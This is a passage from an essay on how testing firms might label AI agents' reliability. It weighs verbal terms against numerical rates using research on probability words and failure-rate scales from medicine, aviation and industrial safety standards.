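Surveys like these can't show that belief causes the reading, since some people may simply have given their own opinion.

When an AI agent is labelled "reliable", an enthusiast will probably take the word to mean a higher success rate than a sceptic will. The evidence is only moderate, because it comes mainly from one politically charged subject. Still, deployers choose which agents to consider, and the person who proposed buying the agent is probably the enthusiast. A company could have a sceptical colleague write down what the label means to them before discussing it with that person.

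Beliefs can also change how much the phrasing matters. In the experiment with 873 people, Juanchich and colleagues varied whether a temperature forecast assumed low or high greenhouse gas emissions. Most participants already expected at least as much warming as the low-emission forecast predicted. Describing that warming as "unlikely" rather than as having "a small probability" made participants think that fewer scientists agreed and that the evidence was weaker. For the high-emission forecast, which predicted more warming than they expected, the wording made no clear difference to either judgement.

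By analogy, "the agent is unlikely to fail" should sound least convincing to sceptics, who already expect it to fail, because they may suspect that the tester is arguing with them rather than reporting results. This prediction is more speculative because it rests on one experiment and the pattern was weak or absent for forecasts of winter rain.

### How likely and how sure

A reader may also mistake how sure the tester is for how often the agent succeeds. The IPCC has a confidence scale, separate from its likelihood terms, that runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how good the evidence is and how far scientists agree about it. Under its guidelines, authors should normally use a likelihood term only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state their confidence. A reader who doesn't know this rule can't tell that a "likely" on its own comes with high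 confidence.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, tested whether the people who write the reports keep the two scales apart. They asked IPCC experts what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence. The IPCC's official band for each term is the same at both confidence levels, but the experts gave wider ranges when confidence was medium and moved both ends towards 50%. For "likely", half of their ranges fell within the IPCC's band when confidence was high and 18% when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the share dropped from 42% to 20%.

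Most of these specialists knew the official guidance. Some authors have told interviewers that they regard the two scales as interchangeable. Deployers mostly lack this training and will probably do no better. This prediction is less certain because many of the experts skipped questions and the survey covered only two likelihood terms.

Ordinary language makes the confusion worse. Teigen explains that words such as "chance" and "likely" mostly describe the world, while "sure" and "confident" mostly describe what the speaker knows, and "certain" can describe either. If a testing firm writes that it has "high confidence that the agent is reliable", the firm may mean that the success rate is almost certainly between 90% and 95%, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the agent almost never fails.

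The invoice company might face this problem when it compares two agents, one that got 4,750 invoices right out of 5,000 and one that got 19 right out of 20. The table shows what an enthusiast and a sceptic should conclude about each agent if both revise their expectations based on the test results. The enthusiast starts by expecting 97% accuracy and the sceptic 80%, and each gives that expectation as much weight as 100 test invoices.

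| | 5,000 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 95% | 95% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 94.4–95.6% | 76.4–99.1% |
| Enthusiast's estimate after the test | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Sceptic's estimate after the test | 94.7% | 82.5% |

The two readers almost agree after 5,000 tests, but they are still 14 points apart after 20. So it is reasonable to let weak evidence affect an estimate, as the IPCC experts did. But the estimate should move towards what the reader knows about similar agents, and there is no reason for that to be 50%.

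Readers also tend to treat a narrow range as a sign of certainty. Teigen reports that less numerate people associate narrow ranges with high probabilities, but a narrower range drawn from the same evidence is less likely to contain the true value. A vendor who advertised "94–96%" after 20 tests might therefore sound more trustworthy than one who honestly gave "76–99%".

Mixing up likelihood and confidence could lead the company to make a lasting mistake. It should keep the clerk with either agent for now. After 5,000 tests, the first agent's success rate is almost certainly below 98%, so that question is settled. The second agent might still be good enough, and the clerk's checks would show whether it is within a month or two at no extra cost. But if the tester labels that agent "reliable (medium confidence)" and the manager takes this to mean a lower success rate, the company may reject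 it without finding out. Anthropic created a similar ambiguity when it raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain.

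## Printing numbers beside the words or in place of them

A testing firm could prevent many of these misreadings by printing numbers. It could put a table of its bands on another page, or show the band in a tooltip when a reader hovers over the word. It could use the combined format, which prints the band beside the word, as in "highly reliable (95–99%)". Or it could print only numbers. Experiments on intelligence forecasts strongly support putting numbers where readers can't overlook them, but it is less clear whether the word is worth keeping as well.

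### Why a separate table hardly helps

Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 participants to four groups. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The first group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the ICD 203 table of bands, the third could see each band in a tooltip, and the fourth saw it in brackets after the word. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest percentages they thought the report's authors meant.

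| Format | Average overlap between reader's range and band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Linked table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Band in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the tooltip did little, partly because about half of the people who had them never looked. In the table group, 47% clicked the link at least once, typically for about two of the eight sentences. In the tooltip group, 46% reported using the tooltip, typically for four or five sentences. The researchers had added instructions pointing out the tooltip because only four of 12 people in a pilot had noticed it.

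Among people who used the guide at least once, the average overlap was 44% with the table and 49% with the tooltip. These figures probably overstate how well both formats work, since people who look up a definition are likely to be careful readers anyway. Even so, both are well below the 66% for brackets.

A second experiment suggests that forgetting to look up the definitions is only part of the problem. Mandel and Irwin showed participants NATO's list of terms just before the forecast and let them look back at it. Among those whose forecast used only a word, half had a list that included NATO's numerical bands and half had a list with only the words in order. Seeing the bands raised the average overlap from 33% to 40% and made no clear difference to best estimates. A firm that defines "highly reliable" on its methods page helps anyone who wants to check its work, but most readers will go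 on using their own definition.

Printing the band in the sentence also worked in Budescu's climate surveys, though fewer readers gave estimates inside the band. This may be because ICD 203's bands don't overlap and seem closer to ordinary usage than the IPCC's.

### Two ways to measure overlap

The 66% depends on a scoring rule that some researchers consider too harsh. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the official band is 5–20%. The two ranges overlap from 5% to 15%, which is 10 points. Wintle and colleagues divide this overlap by the ranges' combined span, from 1% to 20%, and get 10/19, or 53%. Mandel and Irwin divide it by the width of the reader's own range and get 10/14, or 71%.

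If the reader's range runs from L to U and the band from l to u, the first measure is:

100 × (min(U, u) − max(L, l)) / (max(U, u) − min(L, l))

It falls below zero when the ranges don't touch, so a reader who is far off scores worse than one who is only just outside the band. The second measure subtracts the parts of the reader's range that stick out above or below the band:

100 × (1 − (max(U − u, 0) + max(l − L, 0)) / (U − L))

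The choice of measure matters most for readers who give narrow ranges. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55–80%. Someone who takes it to mean 60–75% scores 60% on the first measure but 100% on the second. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, defend the second. They argue that an analyst who writes "likely" means that the chance lies somewhere within the band, not that every value in the band is equally probable, so a reader with a narrower range in mind hasn't misunderstood the word.

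They rescored the answers that Wintle and colleagues had collected, leaving out some contradictory ones that the original analysis had rearranged. The average overlap rose to 51% for words alone, 60% each for the table and the tooltip, and 82% for brackets. Brackets still had the highest overlap by a wide margin, so the case for printing the band doesn't depend on the scoring formula.

Neither formula measures whether a deployer will make the right decision. A narrow reading inside the band can lead to the wrong decision if the deployer's threshold is inside the band too. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 96% is labeled "highly reliable (95–99%)". One manager takes this to mean 98.5–99% and another 94–97%. The first gets a perfect score on Mandel and Irwin's measure and the second gets 67%. But the first will conclude that the agent beats the invoice company's 98% threshold and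 take the clerk off checking, which will cost the company $4,000 a month, while the second will keep the clerk.

### Whether to keep the word

Mandel and Irwin tested numbers alone, which Wintle and colleagues did not. Each of their 1,202 participants read one forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Some read that the outcome was "likely", some that it was "likely (namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance)", and some only that there was a 60–90% chance. Others read the equivalent forecasts for "unlikely", which NATO defines as 10–40%.

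| | Word alone | Word and band | Band alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimates inside the band | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Answered exactly 50% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

The readers who saw only a word gave a median estimate of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just read a list that put the two words on opposite sides of 50%.

People answer 50% when they mean "an even chance", but also when they have no idea. About 11% of the word-only group answered 50% and gave nearly the same figure for their lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other two groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people couldn't translate the word into a number. Alternatively, because the forecast was about *half* of the civilians, 50% may already have been in readers' minds, and those who saw no other number had nothing to replace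 it with. That would help explain why the word-only group did so much worse than the one in Wintle's experiment. But it can't be the whole explanation, because estimates from words were still closer to 50% than estimates from numbers after the researchers removed everyone who had answered between 49% and 51%.

Of the people who read only a numerical range, such as 60–90%, 31% still gave a best estimate outside it. The share was the same when a word accompanied the range, so the word can't explain these answers. As in the climate surveys, some readers may have given their own opinion. Others were probably careless, since about 19% of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest figure or above their own highest.

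The difference between 72% and 75% could easily be due to chance. On this evidence the word added nothing to the number, so Mandel and Irwin question why organisations keep it. Budescu's group had recommended printing both. Ho and colleagues, who include Budescu and Mandel, found that bands fitted to everyday usage work better for both climate and intelligence terms. The two sides' views have since moved closer together, and Mandel and Irwin cite a 2021 critique of word-and-band schemes that Budescu wrote with Mandel and Thomas Wallsten.

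#### A definition that looks like a result

A more serious objection to the combined format is that readers can't tell what the printed range describes. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word and is the same every time the word appears. A reader could easily take it for the analyst's estimate of this particular event, when the analyst may believe the chance is 75–85%.

For an AI agent, this confusion could hide the result the deployer needs. Suppose an invoice agent gets 4,925 of 5,000 test invoices right, or 98.5%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 98.1% to 98.8%, entirely above the company's 98% threshold, so the company should let the agent work alone and save $1,000 a month. But the firm prints "highly reliable (95–99%)". Even if a manager reads this as the firm intends, they learn only that the rate could be above or below 98%. A manager who mistakes the range for the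 test's margin of error will also think that 5,000 invoices were too few to tell which.

The firm would help the company more by printing "98.5% (98.1–98.8%)", with or without a word.

#### If the word stays, the number should come first

The order of the word and the number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". Participants had to pick an outcome that fitted the description. They tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what was possible when "unlikely" appeared alone or before the number, but not when the number came first.

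The number-first version even had a slight advantage over the number alone. Answers to "20% chance [unlikely]" fell fairly evenly above and below the correct one, while most answers to "20% chance" fell below it. This is one of the few findings that favour keeping the word. A finding from medicine favours dropping it, since adding a word to the stated frequency of a side effect made patients overestimate that frequency more.

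*Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, by Dhami and Mandel, reviews research in which forecasters who put the word before the number lost more credibility after a wrong forecast than those who put the number first. A firm that wants to keep its verbal ratings should therefore print "95.5%, highly reliable" rather than "highly reliable (95.5%)".

### Hidden advice and lost credibility

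Words may appeal to people who write ratings because words suggest what to do. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, on how this affects trust. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a percentage that earlier research had matched to the word, such as 20% or 70%. Participants were then told that they had acted on the forecast and gained or lost by it, and they rated the adviser.

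After a low forecast, an adviser who had given a percentage kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely" if the shares rose anyway, but less if they fell. After a high forecast, it made no difference to credibility whether the adviser had used a word or a number. Both experiments produced this pattern.

Collins and Mandel explain this by directionality. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit or blame for that advice. "A 20% chance" of a large gain could be a reason to buy or not to buy. In the second experiment, participants rated words as clearer about the adviser's recommendation than about the probability, and numbers as the reverse. After the researchers controlled for whether clear advice had turned out well, the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no remaining association with the adviser's credibility.

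Calling an agent "reliable" is like giving a high forecast, so replacing the word with a number probably wouldn't affect a tester's reputation. Statements about failures are different. Suppose an agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong supplier. If the tester writes that this is "unlikely", most customers will see no wrong payments in their first few weeks and will think well of the tester. The few who see one will feel badly advised. A tester who cares about the average customer's opinion therefore has a motive to write "unlikely", even though the number would be more useful to every customer. This reasoning goes some way beyond the experiments, which involved a single imaginary investment.

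Collins and Mandel propose separating the forecast from the advice, with numbers for the forecast and reasons for the advice. A report on the invoice agent could give its success rate as 95.5% and add, "If a check costs $2 and a mistake costs $100, keep the clerk." A company with different costs can ignore the advice and still use the rate.

### The worry about false precision

Many organisations share the UK Government's worry that numbers look too precise, and research has not changed their minds. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) note in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* that Western intelligence organisations still recommend verbal terms, often with numerical bands attached.

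From 2004 to 2011, an intelligence unit in Canada's Privy Council Office put a score out of ten after its probability words. The unit covered the Middle East and Africa, according to an article by Mandel in the magazine Policy Options, and its director, Alan Barnes, had the analysts add the scores. For example, they might write that it was "*very unlikely* (1/10)" that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months.

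His analysts were reluctant at first. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, reports that they thought numbers were hard to work out for one-off events and would give a false sense of precision, and that they feared managers would use the numbers to score their performance. That last concern is reasonable for an analyst, but readers have equally good reason to want numbers that make scoring possible.

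Wintle and colleagues report Barnes's observations that the analysts got used to the numbers, and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements in their reports and made the uncertainty more transparent. Barnes was describing his own project and had no second unit to compare it with. The trial is good evidence that a working office can adopt numbers, but weak evidence that doing so improved its readers' decisions.

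A number, such as a score out of ten, can also be as coarse as the judgement behind it. Readers wouldn't take "7/10" to mean that the analyst had ruled out 72%. Tenths would be too coarse for the invoice agent, because 96% and 99.9% both round to 10/10, but a tester can use a scale as fine as the data support.

In an earlier American trial, the Defense Intelligence Agency added percentages to some reports in 1976, along with letters showing how much confidence the analyst had in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most of those who replied favoured the percentages, but few cared for the letters, so the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one of its products.

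People who disliked the percentages may not have replied. Readers also said that percentages increased their confidence in the information, which is what critics of false precision fear. Dhami and Mandel review an experiment that tested this fear on national security officials. Officials who read numerical probabilities did not make riskier decisions than those who read words, and did not become overconfident in their decisions. They were also more willing to gather further information. This is evidence against the fear, though it comes from a single study.

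#### What experts and other readers prefer

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Most non-experts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly split. Yet most people in both groups considered numbers more informative.

With only 41 analysts, the even split is a rough estimate. It fits an older finding, which Dhami and Mandel call a paradox, that most people would rather express uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers. Analysts both express and receive uncertainty, while a deployer reading a label only receives it, so the non-experts may be the better guide to what deployers would like.

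Expertise made people's readings more consistent, but less than one might hope. Irwin and Mandel asked for best estimates and for lower and upper limits at different points in the session, separated by other tasks. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave figures for "likely" and "unlikely" that contradicted one another. If many people don't keep to one meaning for a word during a short experiment, a manager probably won't between reading a test report and deciding about the clerk several weeks later.

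#### Readers who are bad with numbers

Words don't help readers who can't cope with numbers, though this is another common defence of using them. Wintle and colleagues, as well as Mandel and Irwin, found that people who were worse with numbers also agreed less with the official meanings of the words. Mandel and Irwin found the same for people who were worse at verbal reasoning. In an earlier article, *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2020) argue that training and practice can reduce the problems with numbers, whereas vagueness is built into words.

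### How to be imprecise in numbers

A tester who isn't sure of an agent's success rate can give a range instead of a vague word, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. For the agent that got 19 of 20 invoices right, "95%, probably between 76% and 99%" makes it clear that the test was too small to estimate the rate precisely. If the report just calls the agent "fairly reliable", the company can't tell whether the tester had little data, had plenty of data about a mediocre agent, or was being polite.

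Readers also misunderstand ranges, as Dhami and Mandel describe in their review. Some assume the middle of a range is the most likely value, some that every value is equally likely, and a few that the two ends are the most likely. Some take the top or bottom figure as the real answer. Ranges can also make people put off decisions. In one study, nearly half of the participants waited for more information even though they had a best estimate, waiting carried a penalty, and the information was losing its value.

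Giving a best estimate with the range removes some of these problems, because readers have less to guess. The tester should also explain what the range means. For example, the tester could write, "We estimate 95.5%. Allowing for chance in which invoices we tested, the true rate is probably between 91.7% and 97.6%." This is longer than "highly reliable", but it is only two sentences.

A best estimate is also easier to calculate with. In studies that Dhami and Mandel review, people who had to average or multiply probabilities did better with single figures than with words, and ranges were no better than words. A company has to multiply probabilities when it uses two agents in a row. Suppose one reads invoices correctly 97% of the time and another schedules payments correctly 98% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, about 95% of payments will go through correctly (0.97 × 0.98). If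 both agents were just labelled "highly reliable (95–99%)", the combined rate could be anywhere from 90% to 98%. And if the labels had no numbers, a manager would probably assume that the combined process was highly reliable too.

Where ease of writing matters more than clarity, Mandel and Irwin don't object to words, and they think a fixed list is probably better than letting everyone choose their own. That exception might cover a colleague's remark over lunch that the new agent is "pretty reliable", but hardly a report from a testing firm that has the figures in a spreadsheet.

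### Dashboards, product listings and contracts

Nobody seems to have tested these formats on labels for AI agents. The experiments used short texts that participants had agreed to read, but deployers will see labels in busier settings. The advice that follows is therefore a set of predictions, each better supported the more closely the setting resembles the experiments.

A manager's dashboard for supervising agents has little room for text, so a designer will be tempted to show one word and put the band in a tooltip. More than half of Wintle's tooltip group ignored the tooltip, even with instructions. A dashboard user has more opportunities to discover the tooltip than those participants had, but also more time to get used to the word and stop wondering what it means.

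Coloured or shaded badges do not solve the problem. Dhami and colleagues asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to judge how likely it was that people in a network chart belonged to an insurgent group. The lines in the chart showed the probability by a word, by their darkness or by their thickness. Participants distinguished the probabilities less well by thickness than by words, and no better by darkness. Their judgments varied a good deal from person to person in all three formats. Nobody had told them whether darker meant more likely, so a legend would presumably have helped, but it would be another table separate from the rating itself.

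It would be better to print the number in place of the word, for instance "96.1% correct (1,922 of 2,000 this month)". A dashboard can show a live figure only while somebody is checking the agent's work. Once the checking stops, it should show the last measured rate and its date, because a percentage that looks current but hasn't been measured would be false precision.

**Product listings.** A buyer comparing 20 agents in an online marketplace will see one line about each. If the listings show only "highly reliable", the buyer has to open each tester's definitions to learn what it means, and the experiment with the linked table suggests about half of buyers won't open even one. Those who don't will probably assume the words mean the same thing throughout the marketplace, although one tester may use "highly reliable" for anything above 90% and another for anything above 99%.

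Verbal ratings are useful in a marketplace because buyers like to filter a long list before they read it. A marketplace could let them filter by number instead, and show "95.5% correct (191 of 200 test invoices)" on the listing. The number of tests matters as much as the percentage, because sorting by percentage alone would put an agent that passed 20 of 20 tests above one that passed 4,975 of 5,000.

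**Contracts.** Lawyers normally define a term once, near the beginning of a contract, and use it throughout. For everyone else, this works like a linked table. The manager who has to decide whether to keep the clerk may see only a page with the promise that the agent will be "highly reliable", and will read that phrase the way they already understood it.

Repeating the band each time would help the manager but not the lawyers. If the contract specifies "highly reliable (95–99%)" performance, the supplier could argue that 94.9% is close enough, or that the band defines a category and doesn't guarantee this agent's performance. Even a single figure can be ambiguous. Mandel and Irwin point out that people may read "98%" as exactly, roughly, at least or at most 98%. A contract should state a minimum, such as "at least 98% of invoices in each calendar month", and define what counts as a correct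 invoice. The two sides also have to agree on what happens when the agent misses the minimum, because even an agent whose true success rate is 98.5% will do so in about 3% of months, assuming 2,000 invoices a month and independent mistakes.

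## Verbal scales for rare failures in medicine, aviation and industrial control

An agent that gets 99% of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices right makes 20 mistakes a month. At 99.9% it makes two, and at 99.99% it makes about one every five months. All three success rates fall in the IPCC's top category, "virtually certain", although the worst agent makes 100 times as many mistakes as the best.

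Drug regulators and safety engineers use verbal scales that distinguish between rare failure rates. The scales describe how often something fails rather than how often it succeeds, and each category covers rates ten or 100 times lower than the one before. People who haven't learned the definitions still misread the words, but the rules behind the scales are worth copying.

### Side effects, from "very common" to "very rare"

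In the EU, each medicine has an official summary for health professionals that lists its side effects. European Commission guidelines from 2009 sort side effects into five bands by how many patients they affect. The last column of the table applies the same bands to an invoice agent's mistakes.

| Term | Patients affected | Mistakes in 2,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 200 or more |
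| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 20–200 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2–20 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.2–2 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 0.2 |

The company's break-even failure rate of 2% is inside the "common" band, so even this scale wouldn't tell it whether to keep the clerk.

The Commission also controls how manufacturers choose the word. Manufacturers may not write that a medicine is "well tolerated". If two sources of data point to different frequency groups, they must normally use the more frequent one. They must also combine reports of sedation, sleepiness and drowsiness, because listing these separately would make one side effect look like three rarer ones. A tester could similarly make an agent look better by counting mistyped, outdated and swapped account numbers as three "rare" failures.

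Manufacturers can't base the frequency word on how many doctors and patients happen to report a side effect. Customer complaints would also be a poor basis for rating an agent, since many customers never notice a mistake or mention it. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) template for cancer drugs puts the frequency bands next to the number of trials and patients and the median length of treatment, so a doctor can see how much evidence there is.

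Patients take these words to mean far higher risks than regulators intend. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 120 people taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read a number instead. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

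The official band for "rare" ends at 0.1%, so the average estimate of 18% for the word was at least 180 times too high. A few very high estimates, such as 50% from one patient in 25, could explain the average of 2.1% for the number. But for the average to reach 18%, more than a third of the patients would have had to answer 50%.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and also found that the usual verbal frequency terms consistently made people overestimate the risk of side effects. However, many studies in this field use imaginary prescriptions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* covers 33 studies, only 14 of which included actual patients, mostly in hypothetical scenarios.

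In 2016, Knapp and colleagues tested whether putting a number beside the word would solve the problem. According to Mandel and Irwin, some participants read about the risks of a cancer treatment in words with upper limits, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", while others saw only the limits. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that also saw the words overestimated them far more and gave more varied answers.

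This result is worse for the combined format than Mandel and Irwin's own, in which adding NATO's words to the numbers made little difference. The choice of words may explain the difference, since a word that contradicts its number probably does more harm than one that repeats it. "Likely" is a natural description of a 60–90% chance, but few people would call something "common" if it happened to one person in 50.

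A testing firm that borrowed the European scale should therefore use the numerical bands without the words. If it wrote only that wrong payments are "rare", many managers would expect far more than one in 1,000 and pay for checks they don't need.

### What "extremely improbable" means in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits how often a failure may occur according to how much harm it would do.

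| Severity | Typical harm | Most frequent category allowed | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

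Calling a failure that happens once in 10,000 flight hours "probable" makes more sense over an aircraft's whole life. The FAA also defines a "probable" failure as one that it expects each aircraft to have at least once. If an airliner flies 60,000 hours, a fault with that rate will occur about six times. The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it does not expect any aircraft of that type to have it. If 1,000 airliners fly 60,000 hours each, a fault with a rate of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 6% chance of happening at all.

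The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems. They then assumed the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and divided the target equally among those ways.

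These were rough guesses, but the method is useful because it starts from the total harm people will tolerate. Suppose the invoice company processes 24,000 invoices a year and will tolerate one payment to the wrong supplier. If it can think of ten ways for that to happen, each can happen at most once in 240,000 invoices.

Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours by flying, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which are higher. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion.

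That calculation is very sensitive to shared causes. If one failure in 100 comes from a power fault that disables all three units, they will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. The FAA therefore counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, and it doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. It also won't accept a calculated rate of one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

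If a failure can occur only during landing, the FAA also doesn't let manufacturers average its risk over the hours of cruising. Suppose an agent processes 2,000 invoices, 20 of which come with new bank details, and pays the wrong account for two of those 20. Its error rate is 0.1% across all invoices but 10% on those with new bank details. A company whose suppliers often change banks needs the second figure.

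### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least dependable, to SIL 4, the most. *Concepts and Requirements*, a course chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the permitted failure rates for each level.

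| Level | Chance of failing when needed (for systems needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (for systems needed more often) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

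A level applies to a particular safety function, not to a product. An overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The required level depends on the danger. If a plant would have a fatal accident every ten years without protection, a safety function that fails one time in 80 would reduce that to one every 800 years.

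Manufacturers also quote levels for individual parts, but the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that buyers must check the whole safety function. The same warning would apply to a company that bought an agent because its underlying model had a good rating.

To earn a SIL, suppliers must show a low failure rate and provide evidence about design and production, with more detail required for higher levels. They may also need backups for parts whose behaviour is hard to predict. NTNU gives the example of a smart sensor for which 85% of failures are harmless or detected automatically. It needs a backup to reach SIL 2, while a simpler, well-understood part with the same figure does not. An AI agent would surely belong with the smart sensor, because nobody can fully determine how it will behave when something goes wrong.

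The invoice company's backup is its clerk, and people are not very dependable in that role. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will typically fail to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best. The typical operator therefore falls just short of SIL 1. These figures are for people responding to alarms, and a clerk checking thousands of mostly correct invoices could well do worse.

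If the clerk misses one mistake in ten, checking becomes slightly less worthwhile, and the company's threshold falls from 98% to about 97.8%. Missing a wrong date hardly matters, but the company can't rely on the clerk alone to check large payments.

A new edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), was close to publication when voting on it closed on 13 November. It clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope, but its AI requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis. For everything else it refers to outside guidance, so testers of AI agents will have to look elsewhere for a detailed method.

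### Failures per task, per hour and per day

Even at a failure rate that sounds low, one in 1,000 tasks, an agent that does 2,000 tasks a day will fail twice a day on average. If its failures are independent, only about 14% of days will pass without one.

The right word for this agent depends on whether its failures are counted per task or per hour. Its failures per task are "uncommon" on the European scale. If it works around the clock, it fails about 0.08 times an hour, which is more than 80 times the FAA's upper limit for "probable". Its failure rate per task would qualify for SIL 2 if people needed it only once a year. Since they need it all day, the hourly limits apply, and its hourly failure rate is thousands of times higher than even SIL 1 allows.

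A tester should normally report failures per task, so that customers who use an agent at different rates can each work out how often to expect a mistake. They can't work this out from the word "rare". If an agent fails on one invoice in 1,000, a shop with 50 invoices a month can expect a mistake every 20 months, while a company with 2,000 a day can expect two mistakes daily.

The tester should also count serious failures, such as wrong payments, separately from minor ones, partly because severity affects how readers interpret words like "unlikely".

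### How many flawless runs it takes

Counting serious failures separately makes testing expensive, because the tester has to show that something hardly ever happens. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

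n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small rates, this is about 3/p.

| Claimed failure rate | Flawless runs needed | Time needed at 2,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 5 days |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 weeks |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 15 months |

The company pays $2 to check an invoice, so these tests would cost about $600, $6,000 and $60,000.

The European Commission uses the same approximation for unexpected side effects found after a medicine goes on sale. If none of the 3,600 people in suitable trials had the side effect, its true rate could be as high as 3/3,600, or one in 1,200, so the manufacturer must call it "rare" rather than "very rare".

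By that rule, the report on an agent that handled 200 test invoices without a wrong payment would have to list wrong payments as a "common" failure, because 3/200 is 1.5%. A test of 200 invoices is too small to rule out a rate of 1.5%, even if the label seems unfair to the agent. Testers would have to limit the rule to failures they have some reason to expect, such as those seen in similar agents. Otherwise every report would include a long list of "common" failures that nobody has ever seen.

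A test that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs has half the failure rate the 0.1% standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent could fail only about once in 28,000 runs.

Testers can allow some failures if they plan a larger test. If they allow one, they need about 470 runs to support a failure rate below 1%, or about 4,700 for 0.1%. They have to choose the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand. A vendor whose agent fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, but that chance rises to 14% if the vendor can try three times and publish the best result.

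### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

**Changing models.** A provider can change the model inside an agent overnight, whereas a valve stays the same until someone replaces it. Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Engineers can often trace which systems a new pump will affect, but nobody can reliably predict which invoices a new model will read differently, so most of the testing has to start again. The model would probably be replaced before the 15-month test in the table was finished.

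Changes cause incidents even in conventional systems. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems. Changes made after the system entered service were the main cause of 20% of them, and mistakes in the specification caused 44%. Similarly, an AI agent with a perfect test score can still mishandle refunds if the company forgot to tell it how to handle them.

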